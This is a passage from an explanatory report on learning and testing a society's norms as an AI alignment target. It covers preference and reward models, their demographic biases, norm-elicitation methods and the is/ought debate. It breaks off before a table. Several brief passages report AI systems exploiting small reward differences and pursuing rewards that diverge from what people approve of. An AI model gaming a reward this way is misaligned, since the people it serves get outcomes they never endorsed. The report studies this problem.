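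A single model that ignored the three values and learned only to score routes matched 96.4 per cent of choices, far more than the three groups did. Each person had compared different routes, so a flexible model may have done this partly by memorising answers. But Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that a weighted sum of simple values can't fully explain what people chose. They give up some accuracy for a model that people can understand.

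None of this is evidence about norms in the sense used here. The passengers chose what suited them, and few people disapprove of a stranger for taking the slow train. Researchers could use the method to learn about norms if they surveyed people on which conduct they approve of.

The 2026 study is closer to the question of conduct because it compares whole trajectories, but its firefighters and drivers were all simulated. The 15 firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives above all else, and the 28 drivers weighed reaching their destination against safety and comfort. The earlier method learned from a fixed dataset. In the improved method, members keep comparing trajectories that the learned policies produce, which raised representativeness among the drivers from 77.1 to 90.8 per cent. But conciseness was only about 0.04 to 0.05 in both societies, so at least two of the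 groups ranked nearly all pairs alike. In some runs, two groups with different preferences led to the same policy.

### Do people agree on what a value means?

The method depends on people agreeing about what each value means, even if they disagree about its importance. In the Swiss study, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues generated the judgements about each value from simple rules, without asking the passengers. A cheaper route always counted as saving money, for example, and a route counted as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. Coherence was a perfect 1, which shows that the model could learn these rules but is not evidence that the passengers agreed.

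Agreement is plausible for cost, since everyone can see which ticket is cheaper. It is less plausible for the values behind many norms. Suppose all 100 residents of the town care only about being considerate to cyclists, but 60 think this means giving a warning and 40 think it means not startling anyone. They give the same weight to the same value and still disagree about honking. The best shared meaning the model could find would have a coherence of 0.6 on this pair.

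If the developer assumes that being considerate means giving a warning, without asking residents what they think it means, the model can fit the choices of the 40 only by giving a low weight to consideration and a high weight to something else, such as quiet. It may predict their choices about honking, but it will be wrong about their reasons. A car that relied on those weights might then drive inconsiderately on their behalf in situations that don't involve honking.

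People also need to agree on more than which option serves a value better. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show this with a small example. A person prefers option A to option B, and B to option C. A scores 1 on the first value and 0 on the second, and B scores 0 and 1. If C scores 0.3 on both, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which is the right order. Now suppose C scores 0.3 and 0.7. Each value still ranks the three options as before, but no weights will work. Preferring A to B requires w₁ > w₂, while preferring B to C requires

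$$w_2 > 0.3\,w_1 + 0.7\,w_2$$

which simplifies to w₂ > w₁. So two people can agree on which of any two options is safer and still need different models, because they disagree about how much safer it is.

The researchers defend their assumption by arguing that many fields, such as medicine, have a near-consensus, and that without one there would be no common basis for comparing groups. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies, where a developer would most want to learn several sets of norms. Even when everyone agrees, the meanings can be hard to learn. The simulated drivers all shared one definition of comfort, but the learned definition differed from it on about a quarter of pairs.

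### Altruism in a kitchen game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) grouped participants by self-reported background. They recruited 300 adults in the United States online, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played three one-minute rounds of a cooking game in which soups earn points. In the first round, the player had a short walk to fetch onions, while a second cook, controlled by a computer program, had a much longer one and regularly asked for help. The player could help by placing an onion on a bridge between the two kitchens, but this left less time to make their own soups.

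In that round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. The difference of about 0.4 standard deviations is statistically significant, but the groups overlapped heavily, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21.

The researchers then used IRL to fit a reward function to each group's first-round play. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot was worth 1, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino model and 0.08 in the White model. Sharing still had a higher value in the Latino model in six new kitchen layouts. The researchers also applied the two numbers to a different task, in which an AI agent could donate money to a poorer one. The agent with the Latino model donated more often. But the researchers matched money to onions by hand, and they had no human players in the donation task to compare the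 agents with.

This is good evidence that IRL can detect a difference between two groups' behaviour, but weaker evidence that the difference is cultural. Men shared more than women, and Oliveira and colleagues report that this effect was twice as large as the difference between the cultural groups. Women made up 77.9 per cent of the White group but only 51.8 per cent of the Latino group. That gap of 26 percentage points would by itself produce a difference about half as large as the one between the groups (0.26 × 2 = 0.52). The difference between the groups remained significant when the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics. But they fitted the reward functions to each group's play without those controls, so the learned values probably reflect the mix of men and women as well as culture.

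The study provides even less evidence about norms, because it measured only what people did. A player who shared nothing might have thought people ought to share but been absorbed in racing the clock, and a generous player might have seen sharing as optional. Players got a fixed payment whatever their score, so they lost only points by sharing. The later rounds also suggest that the learned values were not stable. In the second round the players swapped sides, and a randomly chosen half of them received help. Those players then shared about twice as much in the third round as they had in the first. A model fitted to their third round would have learned a higher value for sharing, although their norms seem unlikely to have changed in a minute. They may have held a norm of returning favours all along but had no favour to return in the first round.

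Oliveira and colleagues mention research in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. A model meant to capture a group's values from one game may therefore capture how the group understood that game instead.

### Whose opinions reward models match

The most widely used preference models, called reward models, score chatbots' answers. Developers usually use the Bradley-Terry formula to fit them to comparisons made by many raters. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined whose opinions seven openly available reward models match. One test used 493 questions from American opinion surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Elle had each model score every possible answer, converted the scores into percentages with the same exponential formula, and compared these with the percentage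 of each group that gave each answer.

Overall agreement with people depended mainly on the model. On a second dataset, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 for all respondents combined, where 1 is a perfect match. But the models tended to match the same groups best. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.67 across all groups, and reached 0.91 for income groups but only 0.3 for ethnic groups. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. They were further from some religious groups and from people with more extreme political views.

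These figures need some care because they depend on the scale of the scores. If one answer scores 0.41 more than the only alternative, the formula gives 60 and 40 per cent. If the model multiplied all its scores by ten, it would rank the answers in the same order, but the formula would give 98 and 2 per cent. A public that splits 60 to 40 would then seem to match the first version perfectly and the second badly. Similarly, a model that gave all answers the same score would seem closest to the most evenly divided groups, even though its scores showed no preference. This could explain part of the pattern Elle found.

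Elle also tried telling the models which group to answer for, such as by adding that the person was born female. This had very little effect, and most models matched the groups better without it. A developer therefore can't count on getting a group's views from a pooled model by asking for them. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

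*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tests 27 models and studies five strong ones in detail. One test, which measures something close to faithfulness, presents a situation and two actions, one that follows a social norm and one that breaks it. The model scores both actions without being told the norm. The five models preferred the action that followed the norm in 88 to 95 per cent of cases. This is evidence that preference models can learn norms, although the test's stories are in English and reflect their writers' norms.

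Another test offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical way to continue a text. A leading model, Skywork-8B, seemed almost neutral overall, but only because opposite biases cancelled out:

| Type of stereotype | Number of pairs | Skywork-8B prefers the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

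Of 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the opposite. Models that did better on a standard benchmark tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more, but not gender stereotypes. The results also vary with the test. ArmoRM-8B showed no significant preference between male and female pronouns in one test, but in the other it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models.

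A reward model starts from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the family of this language model predicted how well a reward model avoids stereotypes better than the reward model's benchmark rank did. The norms in a reward model therefore probably come from the people who wrote that text as well as from the raters. Even with a perfectly balanced panel of raters, a developer would still have to check what the model had already learned from the text.

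The dataset can also record raters' biases. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces gender and ethnic biases from human preference datasets to the image reward models trained on them. An answer's score can also depend on who is asking. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that one reward model scored the same answer higher when the question described a white or male person than when it described someone else.

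Further training can make such biases worse, because a system that maximises a reward exploits small differences in it. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that using reward models to improve generated images made pictures of women more sexualised and reduced the demographic diversity of the people shown.

### One model, several models or a procedure

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways a system can handle disagreement. It can present a range of reasonable views, let users steer it towards a particular view, or express each view in proportion to how many people hold it. A chatbot asked about honking could do any of these, but a car has to either honk or stay silent. Honking at a random 60 per cent of cyclists would probably annoy everybody, even though it would accurately reflect the town's opinions.

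The case for a single aggregate is strongest when people need a common rule. For example, cyclists are safer if they know what a car behind them will do, which may matter more than whether the car honks. The usual objection is that an aggregate lets the majority override everyone else, which *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls a tyranny of the majority. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) replies that developers could in principle combine people's feedback in ways that preserve disagreement. It argues that in practice, pressure to build a consistent product tends to make them smooth disagreement over unless institutions commit them to preserving it.

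Some aggregation methods maximise the satisfaction of the worst-off group instead of following the majority. Suppose a driver can also wait behind the cyclist until the road widens, and each group gives its own rule 10 points, the opposite rule 0, and waiting 5. If 60 residents favour honking and 40 favour silence, honking averages 6 points, waiting 5 and silence 4, so a car that maximises the average will honk. A car that protects the worst-off group will wait, because waiting gives both groups 5 points and either alternative gives one group 0. This seems fair when the split is 60 to 40. But the car would also wait if 99 residents favoured honking and only one objected, so the result depends heavily on who counts as a group.

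Separate models avoid the need to compromise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes methods that group raters by demographics or by their answers and fit a reward model to each group. Other methods adjust a shared model to each user from a handful of that user's preferences. This works well for choosing a train, which mostly affects the passenger, but badly for overtaking, where the driver and the cyclist may belong to different groups. Grouping people by demographics also risks stereotyping them. A system that assumed a White player in the cooking game would not want to share would often be wrong.

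The remaining option is to choose the rule through a procedure. The town council could hold a vote on honking, or bring drivers and cyclists together to work out a rule, and the car would follow the result. Many of the 40 might accept a rule they had voted against if they thought the vote was fair. But somebody would again have to decide who is represented, for example whether cyclists from the next town may vote. A procedure is also too slow for the many small judgements a car makes on every journey.

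These options suit different decisions. Separate models make sense where a choice affects only the person who makes it, and a procedure makes sense for the few disputed rules that everyone has to share. An aggregate is adequate for most of the rest, where people largely agree. A developer needs to see how opinion divides to know which case applies. It is therefore better to keep people's answers separate in the dataset and combine them later, because they cannot be recovered from an aggregate such as 0.41.

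## How can one test whether a learned model matches a society's norms?

Developers usually test a learned model on behaviour that they kept out of its training data. Ziebart and colleagues did this with trips by Pittsburgh taxi drivers. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) has a model score 133 possible paths for a car, then measures how far the model's top choice is from the path an expert driver took.

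A test like this measures how closely a model matches what people do. At the invented junction, the model fitted to the film would predict the next hundred drivers very well, even though it ranks rolling through above stopping. The model fitted to the interviews would fail the same test because it would predict that most drivers stop. To test whether a model matches the society's norms, a developer therefore needs a measure of approval that doesn't come from the behaviour.

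### Three ways to measure approval

The simplest way is to ask people how appropriate an action is, for instance on a scale from 0 to 9. Private answers come close to measuring norms in the sense used here. But people may give the answer that makes them look good. They may also read "How appropriate is it?" as either "Do you approve?" or "Would people around here approve?"

A researcher can instead ask the second question openly. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Dimant and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step version that Bicchieri and Xiao introduced in 2009. Participants first say whether someone ought to do a certain thing, then guess how many of the others said yes, and earn money if they guess correctly. Comparing the two sets of answers can reveal pluralistic ignorance. But the method can find a norm where there is none, because people will guess at a majority view even about things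 nobody minds. The answers may also depend on whether the question asks what is "fair" or what is "appropriate".

In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) asked 199 people to read about someone dividing money with a stranger and to rate each possible division on a four-point scale, from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. The researchers then picked one division at random, and anyone whose rating of it matched the most common rating in the session earned 5 or 10 dollars. Participants earned nothing for stating their own opinion, so they had to think about what everyone else would say. The method assumes that a shared norm is the most obvious thing for them to agree on.

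In the standard version, the person dividing the money has 10 dollars and the stranger has none. With the four ratings converted to scores between −1 and 1, giving nothing scored −0.80 on average and splitting the money equally scored 0.87. Krupka and Weber then had other people play the game with real money. Of the 52 who divided the money, 16 gave nothing and 8 split it equally. A preference model fitted to these choices would score keeping everything ln(16/8), or 0.69, higher than an equal split, which is the reverse of the norm. This real case closely resembles the invented junction, although the raters and players were different people.

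The ratings also show what such a model is missing. Krupka and Weber assumed that the players cared about both money and the norm, so that the value of an action a is

$$u(a) = \beta\,\pi(a) + \gamma\,N(a)$$

where π(a) is the player's payoff in dollars and N(a) is the action's average rating. The choices fitted best with β at 0.656 and γ at 1.858. Keeping everything is then worth 5.07 in total and an equal split 4.90, although the norm's part of the sum favours the equal split by 3.10. The norm had a strong influence on what people did, but money slightly outweighed it. A model that sees only the choices learns the total, whereas faithfulness depends on N alone.

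People's judgments also depend on how an outcome is reached. In another version, both people start with 5 dollars and one of them may give or take. Taking 3 dollars scored −0.67, while giving 2 dollars in the standard version scored −0.44, even though both leave one person with 8 dollars and the other with 2. Anyone who tests a preference model should therefore have people judge whole trajectories, not only results.

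People in the coordination game might match their answers using something other than the norm. Charness and colleagues describe an experiment that put smiling and frowning faces next to the ratings. The faces seemed to distort the answers somewhat where the norm was unclear, but a second study did not reproduce the effect. In *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, König-Kersting (2025) ran two experiments with more than 1,200 people and found that the pattern of answers did not depend on how prominent the paid matching was.

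Disagreement within a society is a more serious problem. According to Charness and colleagues, Republicans and Democrats draw on their own party's norms in the game only if the experimenter makes them think about their party. The game could also mislead in the village where people wrongly believe that their neighbours object to mowing the lawn on a Sunday. Most villagers would rate mowing as inappropriate because they would expect everyone else to. Someone who follows Bicchieri's definition of a social norm might prefer that answer. If a norm is what people actually approve of, private ratings are the better measure, and the other two methods show whether people misjudge one another.

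### Language models and everyday norms

Researchers have used ratings to test large language models. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus. They took ratings from 555 Americans, who had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 to 9, and asked GPT-4.5 to predict each scenario's average rating. Its predictions explained 89 per cent of the variance in the averages. They were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than any participant's.

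Three later models gave similar results. GPT-5 explained 91 per cent of the variance and Claude Sonnet 4 explained 82 per cent. These two and Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to the averages than at least 96 per cent of participants did, even with the models' predictions rounded to whole numbers.

The comparison favours the models, because they were predicting an average while the participants were giving their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a person who rates appropriateness is mostly reporting a shared standard, not a personal preference. If so, the ratings could be wrong wherever people misjudge what others think. A follow-up study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, made the comparison fairer by asking 320 people to estimate the averages too, and the language models still clearly beat the average person.

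Some of the models' errors were large. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.73 for reading in church, but participants' average was 6.43, perhaps because they were thinking of hymns and prayers. All four models rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did, and mumbling there as less acceptable. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same scenarios, so a developer can't rely on one language model to check another. The follow-up found that averaging several models' estimates helped little, whereas averaging people's helped a great deal because people make different mistakes.

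These scenarios came from a single country. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) allows a much broader test, with ratings from 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey covers 150 scenarios, which combine 15 everyday behaviours with 10 situations. Compared with data from about twenty years earlier, norms had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour, so testing a new model against old ratings can be misleading. The samples do not represent whole populations, and on average 70 per cent of the participants in each society were students.

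*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against this survey. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the survey averages did. The models were also poor at telling which societies found a given behaviour more acceptable. For the average scenario, the correlation across societies between their estimates and the survey was only 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. None of them reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when the researchers asked in Arabic.

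The use of student samples does not seem to explain this. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to predict university students' ratings and compared its answers with the students' own, the correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. Newer models may do better, but these results show that a good overall score can hide a serious weakness. According to Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), what people find appropriate varies more between situations than between cultures. Nearly everyone thinks it wrong to listen to music on headphones at a funeral but fine in the street. A model that captures these shared judgements will predict most ratings fairly well in any country, even if it captures almost nothing about how that country differs from others.

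Success by language models on these tests is also weak evidence about models trained on trajectories, because language models learn largely from text, in which people describe what they approve of as well as what they do. Film of a junction shows cars rolling through without stopping, but text also includes manuals that tell learners to stop and complaints about drivers who don't. Reward models have the same advantage because they start out as language models.

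Predicting what people approve of is also different from doing it. Most of the people who kept all 10 dollars in Krupka and Weber's game probably knew what others would think, since 82 per cent of the raters called keeping everything very inappropriate. An AI system might also predict people's ratings accurately but pursue a reward that has little to do with them. In *NormGym*, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes failed even when it could identify the norm.

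### A test that includes the hard cases

A better test would concentrate on cases where what people do differs from what they approve of, because a model fitted to behaviour is most likely to go wrong there. The developer would first collect pairs of trajectories that the model has not seen and measure how often people choose each one. The developer would then run a small pilot survey to find the pairs in which people disapprove of the more common choice, such as stopping versus rolling through at a quiet junction. The test should also include ordinary pairs, to check that the model gets the easy cases right.

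The developer should then have new people judge the pairs, since some will have looked divergent in the pilot only by chance. The raters should say privately which conduct they approve of, not which they would choose themselves. The developer should also record each rater's group. *StARS* (2026), a paper on socially appropriate robots, warns that models trained on aggregated ratings may smooth over meaningful disagreement, and a test that uses aggregated ratings has the same flaw.

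Each pair of scenarios needs enough raters to establish which one people prefer. In the American survey, about 40 ratings per scenario gave a typical standard error of 0.32 points. The standard error of a difference between two such scenarios is about 0.45 (0.32 × √2), so the survey can't reliably order two scenarios whose averages are less than roughly 0.9 apart. The developer should collect more ratings for such a pair or leave it out.

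The developer can then compute the model's discordance with the raters' majority, separately for ordinary and divergent pairs and for each group.

Finally, the developer needs to know how much people disagree. A discordance of 0.2 is poor if nearly everyone agrees about every pair, but good if a typical person differs from the majority on 30 per cent of pairs. To measure how often people differ from the majority, the developer compares each rater with the majority of the *other* raters, so that no rater's answer is compared with a majority that includes it.

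Suppose a developer tests a driving model on 400 pairs, of which 360 are ordinary and 40 are divergent. The model orders 352 of the ordinary pairs correctly but only 8 of the divergent ones. It therefore gets 360 pairs out of 400 right, or 90 per cent. The table compares its discordance with that of a typical rater and of a simple rule that always ranks the more common conduct higher:

| | Pairs | Model | Typical rater | "More common is better" |
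|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 360 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Divergent pairs | 40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |
| All pairs | 400 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Across all pairs, the model does better than a typical person, but this result alone does not show that it understands norms better than most people do. The simple rule also scores 90 per cent, and it uses no information about approval. On the divergent pairs, the model is wrong four times as often as a typical rater and does worse than chance.

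Forty pairs are enough to show this. The standard error of the model's discordance on them is about 0.06, so the true figure is very likely between 0.68 and 0.92. This assumes the pairs are independent, and the developer would learn little more from 40 clips of the same stop sign than from one. Eriksson and colleagues handled a similar problem by checking whether their results held when they resampled whole behaviours instead of single scenarios.

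A developer who plans to train an AI system on the model should also have people judge the trained system's behaviour, because training may produce high-scoring trajectories unlike any in the 400 pairs.

### The closest test so far

No published study appears to have tested a model trained on trajectories in this way, against ratings from a society's members. The closest is *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at the driverless-car company Waymo assembled 4,021 recorded scenes of unusual situations, such as a cyclist losing control nearby. In many of the scenes, trained raters scored three possible trajectories from 0 to 10. Each trajectory started with 10 points and lost 2 if the car did something dangerous or illegal or reacted too late, and 1 if the car braked unnecessarily or made poor progress.

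A driving model whose path closely follows a rated trajectory receives that trajectory's score. The score falls as the path moves away from the rated trajectories, but never below 4. Xu and colleagues compared these scores with the usual measure, the average distance from the recorded drive, for 19 models that researchers had submitted. The two measures were only loosely related. For example, WayNet was among the closest to the recorded drives but scored lower than most of the other models, while HMVLM scored near the top despite being further from the recorded drives than many.

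This is direct evidence that a model can imitate recorded driving well and still be rated poorly by people who judge driving. But the raters applied Waymo's standards, not a society's. A rater who saw nothing wrong with rolling through an empty junction would still have had to deduct 2 points because it is illegal. Some of the recorded drives also came from driverless cars, so the comparison is not purely between human conduct and human judgement.

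Researchers could turn the dataset into a test of norms by showing the same trajectories to ordinary residents and asking which they approve of. Waymo has released ratings for 479 scenes with three trajectories each, which gives 1,437 pairs to compare. But Xu and colleagues chose situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of driving, so people have had little chance to form bad habits in them. Researchers would have to add everyday scenes, such as quiet junctions with stop signs, to get many pairs in which what drivers commonly do differs from what residents approve of.

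## Should a faithful model of a society's norms be an alignment target?

Suppose a developer has a preference model with a discordance of 0, so it ranks every pair of trajectories as the society's norms do. The model describes what people approve of. Before making it an alignment target, the developer still needs a reason to think an AI system ought to do what people approve of.

### From "is" to "ought"

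Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that many AI designers commit the naturalistic fallacy, which is deriving an "ought" from an "is". Their example is the argument that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. The argument is invalid because its conclusion contains a moral judgement and its premise doesn't. An argument from what people approve of is invalid for the same reason. If 90 of 100 drivers think it better to stop at a stop sign, it does not follow that a car ought to stop.

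A developer could make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human values, but Kim and colleagues reject that premise. They point out that most people cheat a little, and that some societies have condoned slavery and racism. In an earlier paper, *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018), they also call the premise self-defeating, because people do not want to have all the values they observe in others.

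The fact that people cheat is a weak objection to a faithful model, because the model ranks conduct by approval and many people who cheat a little disapprove of cheating. Slavery and racism are much stronger objections, because whole communities have approved of them. Kim and colleagues cite Pennsylvania's constitutional convention, where delegates voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny Black men the vote. A model fitted to those votes would give exclusion a reward ln(77/45), or 0.54, higher than inclusion, and an AI system that maximised this reward would turn away every Black voter.

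No Black Pennsylvanians were delegates, so a model fitted to everyone in the state would have given exclusion a smaller advantage, or none. But a wider sample does not always solve the problem, because a majority can approve of a rule that wrongs a minority even when the sample includes everyone.

Developers can keep bad conduct out of the data, but then the norms come partly from the developers. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. This worked because the pedestrians were considerate. The same wheelchair might have learned to jostle people on a crowded street in New York, so choosing whom it watched was an ethical decision.

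Kim and colleagues make a similar point about the Moral Machine, a website that collected over 30 million answers about whom a driverless car should save in a crash. Its designers left race and ethnicity out of the scenarios. Kim and colleagues call the result bad anthropology, because it omits widespread prejudice, and ethically unsound, because nobody checked whether the remaining preferences were acceptable.

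Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, similarly argues that studying what people do or believe cannot tell us what we ought to do, because people could be mistaken. A whole country could be mistaken, just as two raters who reward heroism could be. A developer also has to decide whose behaviour to learn from and whether to exclude people who are clearly unethical, and can't settle these moral questions from the data.

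Gabriel thinks the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. If developers instead looked for the true moral theory and built it into machines, people would still disagree about which theory was true, and some would end up imposing theirs on others.

### Does it help to assume a moral framework?

Inferring values from behaviour already requires assumptions about what people normally want. A developer might therefore also state a moral framework openly and use data only to fill in its details. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, replies that this moves the gap between "is" and "ought" without closing it. For example, some methods assume that each person has a utility function, which puts everything they value on a single scale, and estimate it from their behaviour. Spizzirri regards this assumption as a moral commitment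 presented as a modelling choice. He also thinks it is false, because he agrees with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure.

The answer depends heavily on the framework, as an invented example shows. In a town of 80 established residents and 20 newcomers, custom requires newcomers to give way at every junction. All the residents approve of the custom and all the newcomers object. On an average trip, it saves each resident 2 seconds and delays each newcomer by 15.

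Under the framework "do what most people approve of", the custom has an advantage of ln(80/20), or 1.39, so a driverless car should enforce it. Under the framework "minimise total delay, counting everyone's time equally", the car should ignore the custom, because it saves 160 seconds but adds 300. We can measure approval and delay with surveys and stopwatches, but we can't use those measurements to decide which framework to use.

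Spizzirri is therefore right that the gap has only moved, but moving it can still be useful. Every argument for an alignment target starts from a moral premise, including arguments based on rights or welfare. People can criticise that premise more easily when a developer states it than when it is hidden in thousands of decisions about data. Kim and colleagues show that the claim "machines should reflect human values" needs a defence, but they do not show that every version of it lacks one.

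Berlin's point is also less damaging than it seems, because a model can leave some pairs of trajectories unranked instead of putting everything on one scale. Spizzirri objects that the system must still act, and so must weigh the values implicitly, choose arbitrarily or ask a person each time. But people with conflicting values also have to act, so any agent faces this difficulty, not only one trained on learned norms.

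### Delphi and the descriptive defence

In 2021, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues released Delphi, a language model that predicts moral judgements. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes how they trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, many taken from Reddit and an advice column. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. On new examples, it correctly predicted the judgement 92.8 per cent of the time.

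Critics worried that Delphi, which received more than four million queries from the public, would reinforce popular opinion by giving the most popular answer to moral questions. Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi only describes what people think, like the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions from many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. They said that treating those opinions as binding would require additional arguments, which they did not offer, and they opposed using Delphi to make decisions for people.

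This is a good defence of a model that works like an opinion survey, but not of an alignment target. A survey only records that most people approve of a custom, whereas a car trained on the same opinions enforces it. A model built to describe opinions can also easily be used to guide behaviour. Jiang and colleagues themselves used Delphi to steer a program that writes stories, and several of them later helped use it to guide agents in interactive fiction.

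Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi against a moral standard from outside its data, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 rights from the declaration with 213 kinds of people to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements overall, and with about 6 per cent of those about socio-economic groups such as homeless people. When the statements used "should have" instead of "have", it disagreed with only 0.2 per cent. Delphi may therefore have disagreed with some of the original statements because some people are denied their rights in practice.

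The researchers counted every disagreement with the declaration as a bias and reduced the number with further training. A purely descriptive project would have no reason to do this, since a faithful model of a prejudiced society should disagree with the declaration. The researchers acknowledged that the declaration excludes the opinions of people who support slavery.

Jiang and colleagues also mention, without taking a position on it, a possible argument for treating popular opinion as a guide to what is right. If there are moral truths, averaging many people's judgements might bring us closer to them, just as averaging many guesses gives a good estimate of the number of marbles in a jar.

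The argument depends on how reliable people are. Suppose 101 people judge a moral question independently. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if a common prejudice reduces each person's chance to 40 per cent, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. We could tell which case applies only if we had some other way to find out what is right. Spizzirri makes the same objection to relying on moral truths in general, arguing that even if they exist, nobody has shown how to tell when a record of behaviour matches them.

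### The case for following shared norms

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) later offered the kind of argument that Jiang and colleagues left out. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, they propose that AI systems should aim to behave appropriately, by the standards of the people around them. In their view, people who disagree about fundamental values can still live together because norms and institutions prevent or settle their conflicts. They reject the idea that a society rests on a deep goal that all its members share.

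One advantage of following shared norms is predictability. People who can rely on others to take turns and keep promises spend less effort protecting themselves and cooperate more easily. This applies to machines too. If a driverless car stopped for cyclists where local drivers never do, the driver behind might run into it, even if stopping was the kinder rule. For many norms, predictability is most of what matters. Driving on the left is morally no better than driving on the right, but it is very important that a car drives on the side everyone expects.

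Another advantage is that developers don't impose their own morality on everyone else. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that apparently neutral principles always carry assumptions from their designers' culture. For example, nearly everyone favours fairness, but it can mean equal shares, shares according to need, or rewards according to effort. A developer who programs a machine to be fair has to choose one. People also find it hard to tell which of their own rules other cultures share, because breaking a purely local rule can feel as wrong as breaking a widely shared one.

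This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to replace learned norms with supposedly neutral principles. But following a society's norms is not neutral either, because it favours the people who approve of them. The theory also makes the moral assumption that helping people with different values live together is good. Many people would accept that assumption, but it doesn't justify following a norm that keeps the peace but harms a minority.

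Leibo and colleagues want communities to shape the norms of the AI systems they use, within limits set by the wider society, and they deny that this means "anything goes". Those limits matter a lot. They mention that the US government had to enforce desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), a Supreme Court decision that many people disliked but obeyed. If white residents of a segregated town had customised an AI system to manage school admissions, it would have kept Black children out unless the national rule overrode the local one.

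In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues also define norms differently from this report, as what people generally encourage or discourage through sanctions. In the village where people scold anyone who mows the lawn on a Sunday, although hardly anyone privately minds, a system built on their definition would refuse to mow. That might avoid a quarrel, but it would also help preserve a rule that almost nobody supports.

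In addition to the explicit principles developers give them, AI systems pick up moral patterns from the text and other data that people produce. *Against Coercion* (2026) defends these absorbed norms on evolutionary grounds, arguing that any sufficiently intelligent social being is likely to adopt certain norms because they are stable strategies for cooperation and survival. This is plausible for norms such as keeping promises, but a norm can be stable without being good. Kim and colleagues had already objected to a similar proposal on the grounds that a norm is not a valid ethical principle just because it evolved.

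### Unjust norms and changing norms

Defenders of shared norms accept that some norms are terrible. Leibo and colleagues write that many past societies considered slavery appropriate, and that "appropriate" does not neatly correspond to "morally good". A faithful model of such a society's norms would have ranked returning a slave to the owner above helping the slave escape.

People abolished slavery partly because some of them rejected the norms they had grown up with. *ProgressGym* (2024) describes this kind of moral progress as a counterweight to value lock-in, in which a society's current values become fixed. AI systems trained on today's preferences could copy today's moral blind spots and make them harder to correct.

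Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of how this might happen. Each person has an AI assistant that learns the person's values and also influences them. V stands for the person's values, M for the assistant's model of those values, and E for the values that would best suit current conditions. For a single person, they change as follows:

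$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V) \qquad\qquad \dot M = \lambda(V - M)$$

The first equation describes a person pulled in two directions. The assistant draws them towards the values it has learned, with strength α, and experience draws them towards E, with strength w. In the second equation, λ is the speed at which the assistant updates its model. If E moves at a steady speed, the person eventually follows it with a constant delay of

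$$\text{delay} = \frac{1}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

steps. The table gives the delay when w is 0.05, the default value in the researchers' simulations:

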